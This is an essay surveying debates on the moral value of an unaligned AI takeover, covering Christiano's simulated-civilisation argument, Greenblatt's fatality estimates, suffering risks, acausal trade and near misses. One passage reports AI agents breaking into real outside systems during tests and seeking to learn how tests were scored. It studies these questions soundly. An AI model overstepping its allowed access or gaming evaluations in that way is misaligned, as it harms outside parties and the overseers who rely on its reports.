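The argument in favour of some unaligned AIs begins with the golden rule. Christiano wants to help people who can never repay him, largely because he would have wanted their help if the roles were reversed. He feels similarly about aliens, and an unaligned AI might be somewhat like an alien species, except that we got here first and can decide whether it exists. If excluding it means a serious risk of extinction, or of a worse AI, then "a good cosmic citizen" might prefer to hand over control. He would find this extremely compelling if the AI came from the same range of possible civilisations as we do. A real AI wouldn't, so the argument applies to it only in a weaker form, which he doesn't try to specify.

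### Swapping planets with a simulated civilisation

To find an AI that does come from the right range, Christiano describes a way of building one that he calls completely insane. It goes roughly like this:

1. Simulate the Earth, and keep waiting or restarting until evolution produces an intelligent species with a civilisation.
2. Test whether the simulated people are nice. This means that, in our position, they would give a simulated civilisation control of their world rather than risk extinction.
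3. If they pass, wait until they are slightly less advanced than we are, then show them the real world and hand them the keys.

These people would start out behind us technologically, but they would live inside computers and might run a thousand times faster, so they could soon overtake us. Ecological disaster would hardly threaten them. Aligning an AI would also be easier for them than for us, because it wouldn't think much faster than they do.

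Suppose every civilisation follows the plan, giving up its own planet and getting a new one from whoever is simulating it. Christiano thinks this exchange is much better for everybody than a 10% chance of extinction. The test in step 2 is meant to exclude selfish civilisations, which could otherwise keep their own planet and be given a second one. Only the nice civilisations swap planets, while the others stay on their own and face the risks there. If only one civilisation in ten passes the test, the builders need about ten attempts, but the plan otherwise works the same way.

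We also have a selfish reason to go along with it. We might be inside such a simulation, taking the test, rather than deciding whether to run one. In that case generosity gets us out, though if we're outside, we give up a lot by being generous. This works only if the people running the test can tell real generosity from a convincing pretense.

Another reader thought the test was much harder than it looks. A civilisation that hands its world to any successor is no better than a random one, so a nice civilisation has to check that the next one is nice in the same sense, and the definition refers to itself. The builders also can't just watch what the simulated people do at the decisive moment, because by then those people would be running huge simulations of their own. The builders would have to predict how an alien society would behave, which might be about as difficult as aligning an AI. Christiano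 was more optimistic because he thought anyone able to rerun evolution could test the aliens under many different conditions, and could probably recruit some of them to explain how their society makes decisions.

Nobody is going to build an AI this way. But if the argument is right, at least one kind of unaligned AI would be a good successor, which raises the question of which other kinds would be. Christiano doubts that it would matter if the simulated planets were 10% smaller than real ones, or if the builders made some chance events go in evolution's favour. But a language model trained to do office work is very different from a simulated species, and the thought experiment doesn't show how different an AI could be before it stopped being a good successor. Christiano treats a good successor as a fallback. Even if we knew how to build one, he would prefer an aligned AI, because it would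 leave us free to change our minds.

### Isn't a good successor just an aligned AI?

One reader thought the essay had confused whether an AI has roughly human values with whether somebody deliberately gave it those values. If we'd be happy to hand the universe to the simulated civilisation, the reader argued, surely that's because we expect it to want more or less what we want. By that reasoning, an "unaligned" AI is morally valuable when its values do in fact match ours.

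Christiano uses "aligned" in the narrow sense of intent alignment, which means that an AI is trying to do what we want. An AI that buys you apples because it thinks you like them is aligned in this sense even if you prefer oranges. The simulated aliens aren't trying to do what we want, so they are unaligned even if we admire their plans. The reader agreed that this cleared up the confusion but maintained that an AI's moral worth depends on what it actually does.

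The reader is right that nobody can call a successor good without relying on some values, and that those values will be ours. But "aligned" and "good successor" still describe different machines. A superintelligence that obeys a cruel dictator is aligned in Christiano's sense but would be a terrible successor. Developers might also have different work to do for each, since building a decent mind with its own projects could be much easier or much harder than building one that reliably follows instructions.

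Another reader suggested deciding whether to approve of an AI's unfamiliar projects by asking whether you could imagine wanting the same thing if only inessential facts about you had been different. That seems sensible but, as the reader admitted, it leaves open which facts are essential. Forethought has argued that an alien-looking result shouldn't by itself put us off handing decisions to AIs that pursue the good, because human values will shift dramatically over long periods anyway, and the AIs would only have to do better than a default future that is likely to be poor in many respects. This argument applies only to AIs that do pursue the good, and we might not be able to tell whether a future looks strange because its makers are wise or because they are maximising, say, soft-drink profits.

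### Would they make anything we'd prize?

An AI civilisation could contain knowledge, art or friendship, which many people value for more than the pleasure they bring. Someone who thinks that only experiences matter would count these things only if somebody enjoyed them, and on a person-affecting view they would add nothing unless people alive now shared in them. The AIs would produce such things only if they wanted them or needed them for something else.

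Yudkowsky's own standard for a good future is "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun", which leaves their form fairly open. *Varieties of Doom* breaks this standard into parts and gives a rough probability for most of them: 80% that the AIs would be conscious, 90% that there would be more than one to do the caring, 90% that they would have a valuable sort of boredom, 80% that they wouldn't just seize control of their own reward signal, and 90% that they would keep learning.

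The reasons are mostly practical. A system that predicts each step from the last tends to fall into loops, so a working agent needs something like boredom to break out of them. An agent that cheats on its own rewards can't finish long tasks, so developers run into that problem early and have to solve it before building very capable agents. AIs that want to have fun would probably want to have it together, which requires treating each other reasonably well.

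Multiplying the five guesses as though they were independent gives about 47%. The essay separately supposes that a successor close to us in temperament, trained on human culture and with humanlike rewards, would achieve 70% of what humans could have achieved with the universe. If a successor that lacks any of the five features is worth nothing, the expected value is about a third of what humans could have achieved. The features probably tend to occur together, which would raise the figure. But the five guesses leave out whether the AIs would care about each other as we do, and they depend on the assumption that the practical pressures on today's agents would still shape a superintelligence.

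Beren Millidge made a related case in a December 2025 talk, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*. He thinks human values arose from particular causes and aren't an arbitrary set of specifications. In nearly all ecosystems, a strategy loses its advantage as it becomes common, much as rivals band together against anyone about to take over. If pressures like these helped shape our values, AIs that compete with each other might develop some values we'd recognise.

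A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values* doubted that it would. They argued that an AI that is good enough at strategy doesn't need curiosity or play, because it can work out when exploring is worthwhile, and doesn't need friendship either. An AI that cooperates only because it benefits will betray its allies once it stops benefiting, and the commenter sees no value in that kind of alliance. Competition could therefore preserve the useful behaviour but lose the part we cared about. And if a single AI takes over, it has no rivals to compete with.

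### Do systems trained on human writing inherit human concerns?

Today's AI systems learn from human writing, and it would be odd if that had no effect on their preferences. But Matthew Barnett suspects that many people who expect nothing good from unaligned AI are picturing a paperclip maximiser. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he says they often assume that an AI will be alien, or have random preferences, unless developers make extraordinary efforts.

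According to *Varieties of Doom*, large models trained separately represent the world in such similar ways that researchers can translate between their internal codes without a dictionary. This counts against Yudkowsky's earlier suggestion that two AI designs might have less in common with each other than you have with a petunia. The essay also discusses adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a program mistake an apple for a dog. With newer training methods, the changes that make a program misread a handwritten digit often make it look like a different digit to humans as well, so these examples no longer look like proof that neural networks see nothing as we do. A reader objected that one of the papers behind the essay's claim of convergence shows something more nuanced.

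Even complete convergence would not settle the main question. The essay accepts that models could converge on the same understanding of the world and still have different goals, and that a paperclip maximiser remains possible.

Researchers have also tried to measure models' preferences more directly. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave language models many choices between two outcomes and looked for a set of values that would explain the answers. Larger models chose more consistently, but some models had values their makers would not have picked, such as valuing lives in some countries more than in others, or their own wellbeing above that of some humans. These values concern human matters rather than squiggles, but they don't fully match what people would endorse. The results call for caution, because *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell,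 2025) found that models' stated preferences can change with trivial details of how researchers present the question.

How agents act under pressure may reveal more than their survey answers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems after testers had told them they were in a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

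This is probably closest to Christiano's corporation, which pursues its target with too little regard for whoever is in the way. It doesn't look much like a hidden love of paperclips, and it doesn't look like concern for outsiders.

It's hard to infer a superintelligence's final goals from these incidents. The agents involved had a task and a score, and an AI that controlled the world would have neither unless it set them for itself. What it did with the galaxies would depend on what it wanted once nobody was evaluating it, and no test has put a model in that position. Its goals could also change through further training or its own reflection on them. Someone who treats a strange episode as evidence of alien goals should also give a little weight to the far more common occasions when a model is helpful and behaves normally. They shouldn't give it much, because a system that cared only about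 its score would usually be helpful as well.

### Would it leave anyone alive?

Human survivors on one planet would hardly change how a total utilitarian values the future, but they are nearly all that matters on a person-affecting view. People who value the human species for itself would also care a great deal about them.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expects about 50% of living people to die if misaligned AIs take over, and puts the chance of human extinction in that case at about 25%. He counts people as dead if an AI rewires them against their will so thoroughly that they become someone else. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but he shows how he got his numbers.

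| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die; about 30% of people die on average |
| AIs that want to kill people or drastically alter them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | about 25% of people die on average |

The first row depends on how little AIs would have to give up to keep us alive. AIs that expanded their industry as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take the planet apart. Greenblatt thinks that keeping humans alive would probably delay them by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually control. They could move people into shelters instead of saving the Earth. A very slight wish to keep us alive would therefore be enough, as long as the AIs acted on it.

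He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight wish to spare humans. They might care a little themselves, or they might spare humans as part of a deal with aliens they meet later or with partners in acausal trade, where agents who can't communicate cooperate by predicting one another. A slight wish could still fail if the AIs were very impatient, if rival AIs were racing each other, or if they never got round to acting on it. He puts the chance of failure at 20%, then lowers it to 15% because some AIs might care quite a lot. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.85 gives a 72% chance that humans survive the AIs' expansion. He raises this to 75% to allow for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, which leaves the 25% in the table.

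The extinction figures add up to about 23%, which he rounds to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds another 26 percentage points and brings his total to roughly half.

The estimate depends almost entirely on the 85% chance that AIs care even a little. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes agreed with the structure of the argument but put that chance at no more than 10–15%. With 15%, the same method gives an 87% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity.

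Another commenter thought that Greenblatt had misunderstood what slight caring involves. Someone who likes peaches far more than apples buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. An AI with a slight liking for humans might likewise always find something it would rather do with the resources, particularly as even a billionth of them could amount to a galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he had a different kind of caring in mind. He said that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He finds it plausible that AIs would have some of this restraint, though he doesn't think it's guaranteed.

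Soares replied on Twitter that he was glad they agreed on the main point, that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and at best keep humans as something like zoo animals. But he expected any weak preferences it had about humans to come out distorted. Existing people probably wouldn't be the best way to satisfy those preferences, and if they were, "the result probably wouldn't be pretty". He was also sceptical that AIs would keep us to sell to aliens. In most versions of that scenario, the AI does something to people that most of us would call killing them, then stores a copy that might not run again for billions of years. He didn't think such cases were worth a caveat when telling the public about the basic danger.

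Soares and Christiano had already argued about distorted kindness in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Soares said he might spend five dollars to give all the fish what they want, but not if the same money could help them rise above their present state and learn the meaning of friendship. An AI might likewise want to improve us. Christiano replied that most people who set out to help somebody would ask them first, notice that they hated the plan, and try something else. A helper who was unsure could also leave them alone. He thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and said it would probably be a mistake even if it didn't.

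Greenblatt doubts that, on typical worldviews, moderate disagreements about the death toll should change what anyone does, since a takeover would be a disaster for the rest of the future whatever the toll. That is reasonable for someone who cares mostly about the long-term future, but if only people alive today count, the difference between 25% and 90% of them dying is more than five billion lives.

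## Could an AI takeover be worse than an empty universe?

A galaxy full of squiggles scores 0 if nobody in it feels anything, the same as an empty galaxy. But an AI's civilisation could contain vast numbers of minds that suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) points out that futures in which humans die out could differ tremendously in how much suffering they contain. If the suffering outweighs whatever good the AI produces, the takeover scores below 0, which is worse than an empty universe.

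### How much suffering would it take?

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. Such a future could still score well above 0. If one galaxy in a million were full of torment and the rest were blissful, there would be far more suffering than in all of history, but a total utilitarian would still count the future as a huge success.

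A total utilitarian's score falls below 0 only if the bad outweighs the good over the whole future. Sotala and Gloor count a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1, and a life that never begins as 0. On this count, an empty universe would be better if unhappy lives outnumbered happy ones among all the lives ever lived. It isn't enough for them to outnumber happy ones for a while, because things may still improve. On some suffering-focused views, much less suffering would make an empty universe better. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for torture would prefer an empty universe to one with a single tormented planet.

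Counting lives in this way assumes that a miserable life is exactly as bad as a happy one is good. We can drop that assumption by looking at what the AI does with its computers:

v = h − r·d

Here h is the share of resources the AI spends on the best possible experiences, and d is the share it spends on the worst possible ones. A unit of resources spent on the worst experiences does r times as much harm as a unit spent on the best does good. Everything else the AI does is worth nothing.

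Suppose the AI spends 4% of its resources on happiness and 1% on suffering. If suffering counts as much as happiness, the future's value is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. If suffering counts five times as much, the value is 0.04 − 0.05 = −0.01. The sign changes when suffering counts four times as much, so two people could agree on every fact about this AI and still disagree about whether its future is better than an empty universe.

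There isn't much evidence about how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite psychological research in which bad events affect people more than good ones do. On average, people never fully recover from disability, widowhood or divorce, while the lift from a marriage or a new job fades almost completely. This difference may be specific to brains that evolved to avoid danger, and minds designed from scratch might be able to feel joy as intense as agony. The researcher Carl Shulman assumed this symmetry when he argued that the future would probably contain more happiness than suffering. He reasoned that if civilisations spend some of their resources on producing experiences as efficiently as possible, even a weak preference for pleasure over pain would make total happiness exceed total suffering.

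Sotala and Gloor note, though, that Shulman's argument could fail if a single power without compassion controlled everything and prevented anyone from producing happiness on purpose. A takeover by an indifferent AI would create that situation. Such an AI probably wouldn't produce suffering on purpose either, so whether the outcome was better or worse than an empty universe would depend on how much happiness and suffering it produced as by-products.

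### Workers and test subjects

Pain makes animals avoid damage, and it evolved so widely that it may be the simplest way to get that result. A superintelligence might therefore give something like pain to the robots and software agents it builds to work for it, if this were the most efficient way to make them do their jobs. Sotala and Gloor call such workers "suffering subroutines". Humans evolved compassion partly because they had to get along with each other, but an AI with no equals wouldn't need compassion for that reason.

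The workers might not have many pleasures to compensate. According to one theory of emotion, negative feelings prompt specific responses (fear makes you run, disgust makes you get rid of something), whereas joy prompts open-ended activities such as play, which build up skills and friendships. An AI that ran a command economy would want workers that responded correctly to trouble, but it might have little use for workers that built up their own skills and friendships, so it could end up with workers that felt hardly any joy.

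How much this matters depends on how simple a process can be and still suffer. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, few of the AI's components might have one. The researcher Brian Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, also suspects that much of the work would be monotonous. Once the paperclip factories were running, there would be few accidents and no hunger or predators, and a few intelligent supervisors could look after the rest. A superintelligence might handle nearly everything without consciousness, much as an experienced driver barely notices a familiar road. It might also be possible to motivate minds with varying degrees of bliss instead of suffering. An indifferent AI wouldn't object to this, but it would have no reason to prefer it unless it used fewer resources.

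The AI might also run experiments. It could simulate people in enough detail for them to be conscious, put them in various situations to study their psychology, and then delete them. Bostrom calls this "mind crime". It could also replay the evolution of life on many simulated planets, including all the animals that starved or were eaten, to find out what sort of aliens it might meet.

Tomasik doubts that anyone could simulate a planet exactly on a computer smaller than the planet. If he is right, an AI with a billion planets could simulate at most about a billion worlds in full detail. It could run far more if it simulated the rocks and oceans crudely and saved the detail for living things. Each simulation would then need less computing power but wouldn't necessarily contain less suffering, since the AI would simulate the animals most carefully.

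### Would humans do any better?

Tomasik, who cares mainly about reducing suffering, asked whether a rogue AI would cause more of it than an AI inspired by human values. He listed the main sources of suffering in each case and gave each one a "made-up" number in arbitrary units. The totals here are sums of his entries.

| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worker minds and other subroutines | −20 | −30 |
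| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme projects that humans would regard as crazy | −10 | not listed |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | not listed | −100 |
| Wild nature, real or simulated | not listed | −3.2 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | not listed | −15 |
| Unknown physics that allows a bigger or longer-lasting universe | −100 | −70 |
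| Unknown ways of reducing suffering | not listed | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228 |

Human empathy makes the experiments less cruel in the second column. But human values are complicated and involve a lot of conscious experience, whereas a paperclip does nothing once it is made. People might run enormous numbers of simulations for fun or for their beauty, and some could contain terrible things, such as conscious video game monsters for players to kill. Tomasik doesn't expect most such simulations to involve intense suffering, but the entry is large because there could be so many of them.

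The gap between −210 and −228 is meaningless given what Tomasik calls "huge error bars". Leaving out the two rows about unknown discoveries gives −110 for the rogue AI and −208 for the human-inspired one. The rogue AI's total also depends on whether its goal is to increase something or reduce it. An AI built to eliminate cancer might try to shrink the universe, and Tomasik suggests the −100 for physics could then become +50, which would raise the full total from −210 to −60.

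A total utilitarian can't use these numbers to judge whether either future is better than nothing, because they leave out happiness. A human-inspired future would presumably contain much of it. But for someone who counts only suffering, both futures are much worse than an empty universe, and a takeover isn't clearly the worse of the two. Sotala and Gloor are more hopeful about humans, and think an indifferent AI could cause vastly more suffering than an advanced human civilisation in which people wanted to help each other. Technical control of AI wouldn't guarantee such a civilisation. *The moral blind spot in AI governance*, a paper on AI and large-scale suffering, warns that aligning powerful systems with present values could lock in society's moral blind spots.

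### Near misses

Tomasik also considered what might happen if designers got human values almost right. Suppose they want an AI to create huge numbers of happy simulated people. To save computing power, the AI leaves out some detail, and the people it creates suffer from severe mental disorders. A paperclip maximiser would almost certainly not make this mistake, since creating people isn't its goal. An AI under reliable human control would be less dangerous too, because somebody would notice the problem and fix it. The danger may be greatest when researchers know enough to aim an AI at roughly human values but not enough to keep control of it.

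In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik calls this case MisconfiguredMinds and compares it with a more extreme one called SignFlip. In SignFlip, an AI is built with a perfect description of everything humans value and instructions to maximise it, but a cosmic ray or a programmer's mistake adds a minus sign to the goal. The AI then fills the galaxies with whatever humans hate most, and does so more thoroughly the more accurate the description is.

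Error-correcting memory and independent checks should catch a mistake as simple as that, but people do make such mistakes. In 2016, an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign replied that a fraudulent email sent to the campaign's chairman, John Podesta, was "legitimate". The aide later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". A correct reply or a gibberish one would have done no harm, but a reply that was wrong by two letters gave the hackers access to the account.

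Sotala and Gloor describe a less mechanical version, in which the AI learns its values from people but gives too much weight to the wrong ones. Some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they considered the "improper" dreams it might cause more important than the pain. An AI that learned from human history could adopt a similar principle and apply it to trillions of people.

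A near miss can be worse than a complete miss, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the exchange rate is 5:1. If a squiggle maximiser uses 0.1% of its resources on workers and experiments, and these minds suffer a tenth as much as is physically possible, the future scores −5 × 0.001 × 0.1 = −0.0005. If a near-miss AI uses half its resources on people with damaged minds, who suffer a fiftieth as much as is physically possible, the future scores −5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = −0.05, which is a hundred times worse. Each of the near-miss AI's victims suffers less, but there are far more of them because the AI's goal is to create people.

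Tomasik isn't sure that near misses are worse overall. An AI that had learned most of human morality might avoid burning people alive, while a paperclip maximiser would do so in a simulation if it needed the results. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand consciousness so badly that it created far less of it than an aligned AI would.

A near miss also matters more on some moral views than on others. Tomasik supposes, for illustration, that the future will contain a millionth of the suffering it could. Giving an AI the goal of minimising suffering could then prevent at most that millionth, but if the goal's sign were flipped, the AI would produce the maximum. For someone who cares only about suffering, the attempt is harmful if the chance of a flip is greater than one in a million. A total utilitarian would accept a much bigger risk, because success also brings an enormous amount of happiness.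 If success is worth 1, an empty universe 0 and a flip −5, the attempt is better than an empty universe as long as the chance of a flip is below one in six.

Partial success at alignment is therefore a risk of its own. In Tomasik's account, the risk of a near miss is zero if nobody does alignment research, zero if the research succeeds perfectly, and highest somewhere in between. Nobody knows which side of that peak we are on, so nobody knows whether more research would raise or lower this risk. Stopping the research probably wouldn't bring the risk back to zero, because today's models learn from human writing and their goals tend to involve human matters whether or not anyone is working on alignment.

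Tomasik would rather see research on avoiding near misses than a general increase or decrease in alignment research. One approach, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2017, is to build AIs that never contain a complete description of human values. Such an AI couldn't find the futures we'd consider worse than death, even if somebody flipped the sign of its goal. It also couldn't aim for the best futures, so the proposal counts against ambitious goals such as Coherent Extrapolated Volition.

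Sotala and Gloor suggest giving an AI a simpler fallback goal that takes over if the main one fails certain safety checks. The fallback might be to buy more time for people to work on alignment. They warn against using the reduction of suffering as the fallback, because other superintelligences could then extort the AI by threatening to cause suffering.

### Threats between powerful agents

Suffering among workers and test subjects would be a side effect of the AI's plans. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls such risks "incidental" and distinguishes them from "agential" risks, in which powerful beings cause harm intentionally. Sotala and Gloor give the example of extortion, in which an AI in conflict with someone who hates suffering might create huge numbers of suffering minds to force concessions.

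Threatening to torture people works as blackmail only against someone who cares about them. It wouldn't work against a squiggle maximiser, though threatening to destroy its squiggles could. A single indifferent AI that had already defeated everyone on Earth would have nobody left there to threaten in this way. The danger is greater if several AIs share power and some of them care about people, or if the AI later meets aliens who do.

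Sensible agents might carry out a threat even after it has failed, when doing so uses up resources and gains them nothing. A threat is useful only if the victim believes it, so each side has a reason to bind itself early, either to carry out its threats or to ignore everyone else's. Researchers call this a commitment race. If both sides rush into commitments that clash, they could end up carrying out threats that neither would have chosen after more thought.

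### Is the expected value positive or negative?

In 2024, the researcher Eric Neyman wrote on LessWrong (*Eric Neyman's Shortform*) that people working on AI alignment, including him, hadn't thought enough about whether, by their own values, an aligned AI would lead to a better world than an unaligned one. He asked whether the value of a world under misaligned AI "rounds to zero" or is still substantial. Ryan Greenblatt gave a detailed answer, which the researcher Wei Dai challenged.

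Greenblatt thought an AI takeover was probably somewhat worse than Earth producing no spacefaring civilisation, because aliens might otherwise use the resources. But he considered it much better than nobody ever making heavy use of them. He suggested that perhaps half of a takeover's value would come from the AI itself being valuable and half from acausal trade.

To see how such a trade could work, suppose that the universe is much larger than the part we can reach, or that other universes exist. A civilisation elsewhere that values happy minds might be able to predict what an AI on Earth would do, and the AI, which wants squiggles, might predict the civilisation's behaviour in turn. If each concludes that the other will do it a favour only in return for one, the AI makes some happy minds here and the civilisation makes some squiggles there, without the two ever communicating. Both gain if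 each can supply what the other wants while giving up little of what it wants itself.

Dai asked why Greenblatt thought these two sources of value were positive, and noted that Daniel Kokotajlo had pointed out in 2018 that they could be negative. Dai was very uncertain, but his best guess was that the expected value of a misaligned AI controlling the universe is negative. He guessed this partly because he gives some weight to suffering-focused ethics.

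Greenblatt replied that the best and worst uses of computation seemed relatively balanced to him, with the worst perhaps five times as bad as the best is good. He saw no strong reason for an AI to want anything extremely bad for its own sake. He mostly expected an outcome with about no value, with some chance of one that has some value. He thought incidental suffering would probably be far less bad, per unit of computation, than the best experiences are good. He had also said in his first answer that the welfare of minds doing labour would be a tiny fraction of the long-run good or bad.

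He was also fairly optimistic about threats, because carrying them out wastes resources. He thought agents could avoid a commitment race quite easily. Once an agent understood the right way to make commitments, it could commit to acting as though it had followed that way all along. Greenblatt said it wasn't obvious this would work, but he thought it probably would in practice.

Dai was less optimistic about commitment races, and gave some weight to the possibility that the worst experiences are much worse than the best are good. He also worried that there may be vulnerable AIs elsewhere in the multiverse that others can manipulate through this kind of mutual prediction, and that an unaligned AI here would compete with better-intentioned civilisations to control them. He argued that our universe is so small compared with the multiverse that most of the good or harm our descendants do may come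 from this kind of influence. An aligned civilisation would probably make other places better, while an unaligned one would probably make them worse. That harm could outweigh any good that acausal trade did here.

Greenblatt accepted that the competition was a reasonable concern but doubted it would be large. He thought it unlikely that extortion would capture more than 5% of usable resources, weighted by how much we care about them, and guessed that the gains from trade would be worth more like 10% of the value of our universe. He was "wildly uncertain" about both figures. He also disagreed that our universe being small makes acausal influence more important. Other civilisations would offer influence in proportion to how much they cared about what happened here, so if our universe is a small part of what matters, its direct value and its influence should both be small. Influence could still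 matter more than anything else, but only if civilisations differed a lot in which places they cared about. Greenblatt thought it reasonably likely that most of the value or harm comes from acausal trade for that reason.

His argument about proportions answers Dai's point about size, but it doesn't show whether an unaligned AI's influence would be good or bad. The half of the value Greenblatt attributes to trade is therefore very uncertain. For the other half, which is easier to examine, he guessed in the same answer that AI control without trade would preserve roughly a ninth of the value he'd expect if he were in control himself. At his 5:1 rate, an AI would cancel that by spending a little over 2% of its resources on the worst possible experiences. That is a lot for an AI with no interest in suffering, but not for a near miss. If we start from Soares's estimate of roughly zero, a much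 smaller share would be enough to cancel the value.

### What if aliens would have used the stars?

Greenblatt ranked a takeover above an empty universe but below one left to aliens. We can write the second comparison as a simple condition. Take all the resources that an AI from Earth would control. If Earth produced no spacefaring civilisation, aliens would eventually reach a share s of them and make each unit worth a. The rest would stay empty. A takeover that makes each unit worth u is better than leaving the universe alone only if

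u > s·a.

Nobody has observed an alien civilisation, so every value of s is a judgement. Finnveden's model gave about 0.7. MacAskill's 90% would make it 0.9. It could be close to 0 if Ord is right that we are probably alone. Someone who gives even odds to the 0.7 estimate and to our being alone would get 0.35.

The value of a is just as uncertain. Soares's odds and the generous set of values gave about 0.05 for aliens who aligned their own AI. Someone who expects aliens to do about as well as humans might choose 0.3, and someone who gives extra weight to suffering might choose a negative number. The table shows the value per unit that a takeover has to exceed.

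| Share aliens would reach | Aliens worth 0.05 | Aliens worth 0.3 | Aliens worth −0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.018 | 0.105 | −0.007 |
| 0.7 | 0.035 | 0.21 | −0.014 |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.27 | −0.018 |

Greenblatt's ranking fits the third column. A ninth of the value from the AI itself plus another ninth from trade comes to about 0.22. He ranked the takeover slightly below a universe left to aliens, so s·a must be a little more than 0.22 for him. If s is 0.7, he must expect aliens to achieve more than 0.3 per unit.

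People who expect aliens to do that well often appeal to impartiality. In the comments on *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming*, a forum post about displacing aliens, a reader asked whether alignment should then mean something broader than matching human values. The reply was that the post was for people who want to help everyone impartially. If you value something only because humans value it, an impartial version of your view would also value what aliens value. Soares would disagree, since he thinks we can care about aliens without treating their goals as equal to ours.

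A takeover by a misaligned AI differs from a takeover by another civilisation because aliens who haven't yet built a superintelligence still have some chance of aligning it with good values, while a rogue AI comes from a civilisation that has already failed to do so. Some aliens will fail too, which lowers a. By Soares's odds, evolved aliens take over in five cases for every three in which an alien-built AI does. If those AIs produce nothing of value, the average drops from 0.05 to about 0.03.

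The last column reverses the usual argument by assuming that aliens would on balance make things worse, so an indifferent AI does some good by keeping them out. With s at 0.7 and a at −0.02, a takeover is better than leaving the universe to aliens if it scores above −0.014. The squiggle maximiser with its suffering workers, at −0.0005, is well above this threshold, but the near-miss AI, at −0.05, is below it.

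## Is a world without advanced AI better than an AI takeover?

If people decide against building superintelligence, they are still here and might reach the stars themselves, whereas if humanity died out, only aliens could. Whether a world without superintelligence is better than an AI takeover depends mainly on what humans would go on to do.

### What would humanity do instead?

They might simply stay on Earth. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan worked out how many people that could involve. If the population holds steady for ten million years and each person lives for a century, about 500 trillion people are still to come. Bostrom's estimate for a civilisation that runs digital minds throughout the reachable universe is at least 10⁵⁸ lives. If all these lives are equally good, and the larger figure is the best we can do, Sagan's future scores

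5 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 10⁵⁸ = 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

Someone who adds up welfare would therefore assign practically zero value to both ten million years of technological stagnation and ten million years of steady progress in which narrow AI tools cured most diseases, even though the difference would matter enormously to the people alive then.

A collapse of civilisation wouldn't change the score much by itself. Estimates of the smallest population that could sustain the species range from 150 to 40,000 people, so even a war that killed nearly everyone might leave enough survivors to rebuild. The score depends on whether a recovered civilisation eventually expands into space. Extinction from a pandemic or a nuclear war would score 0, or the value of whatever aliens later did with the space.

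A world without advanced AI could score highly only if humans settled other galaxies. Humans who never lose to aliens would score between 0.21 and 0.48, based on Soares's odds. Bostrom's arithmetic implies that they needn't hurry to leave, but they have to survive until they do.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, with one in ten for unaligned AI, which leaves roughly one in fifteen for everything else. If that remaining risk stayed the same in every century, humanity would have about an even chance of lasting a thousand years and about one chance in a thousand of lasting ten thousand. Humanity would probably survive long enough to settle other stars if it could do so within a few centuries. If settlement took much longer, humanity would have to reduce the risk first.

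The AI researcher Joscha Bach has argued that humanity will probably go extinct without advanced AI, relying on *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of resource depletion. But that study's models projected a fall in population and industrial output, not extinction.

### Closing the gates

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, thinks a world without superintelligence could be very good. In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre (2024) argued that nobody should build general-purpose AI that outperforms human experts: "Not now, perhaps not ever." He pointed out that people could have gone much further with human cloning and advanced bioweapons but chose not to. To prevent such AI from being built, he proposed indefinite hard limits on the computation used to train any one neural network and on how fast the network runs.

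*Engineering the future*, a chapter in the longer 2025 version of Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human*, describes the AI people could still build. He worries most about systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous at once. A program that plays Go better than anyone is capable but narrow, and a small chatbot is general but not very capable. He calls systems like these Tool AI and would allow many of them. Systems with two of the three properties would need careful management, and nobody would build one with all three. Developers could also combine several tools into a powerful system that people can understand, and prove mathematically that a person can shut it down.

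Aguirre thinks we might lose "surprisingly little" without superintelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. He would rather give tools like this to millions of human researchers than build a server farm full of digital geniuses. Cures would arrive more slowly, which he calls "a real cost". But if superintelligence offers something that tools can't, people can build it later, when they know how to do it safely, and almost everyone will still benefit, except those who die in the meantime (which matters a great deal on a person-affecting view). If people rush and lose control, they may not get another chance.

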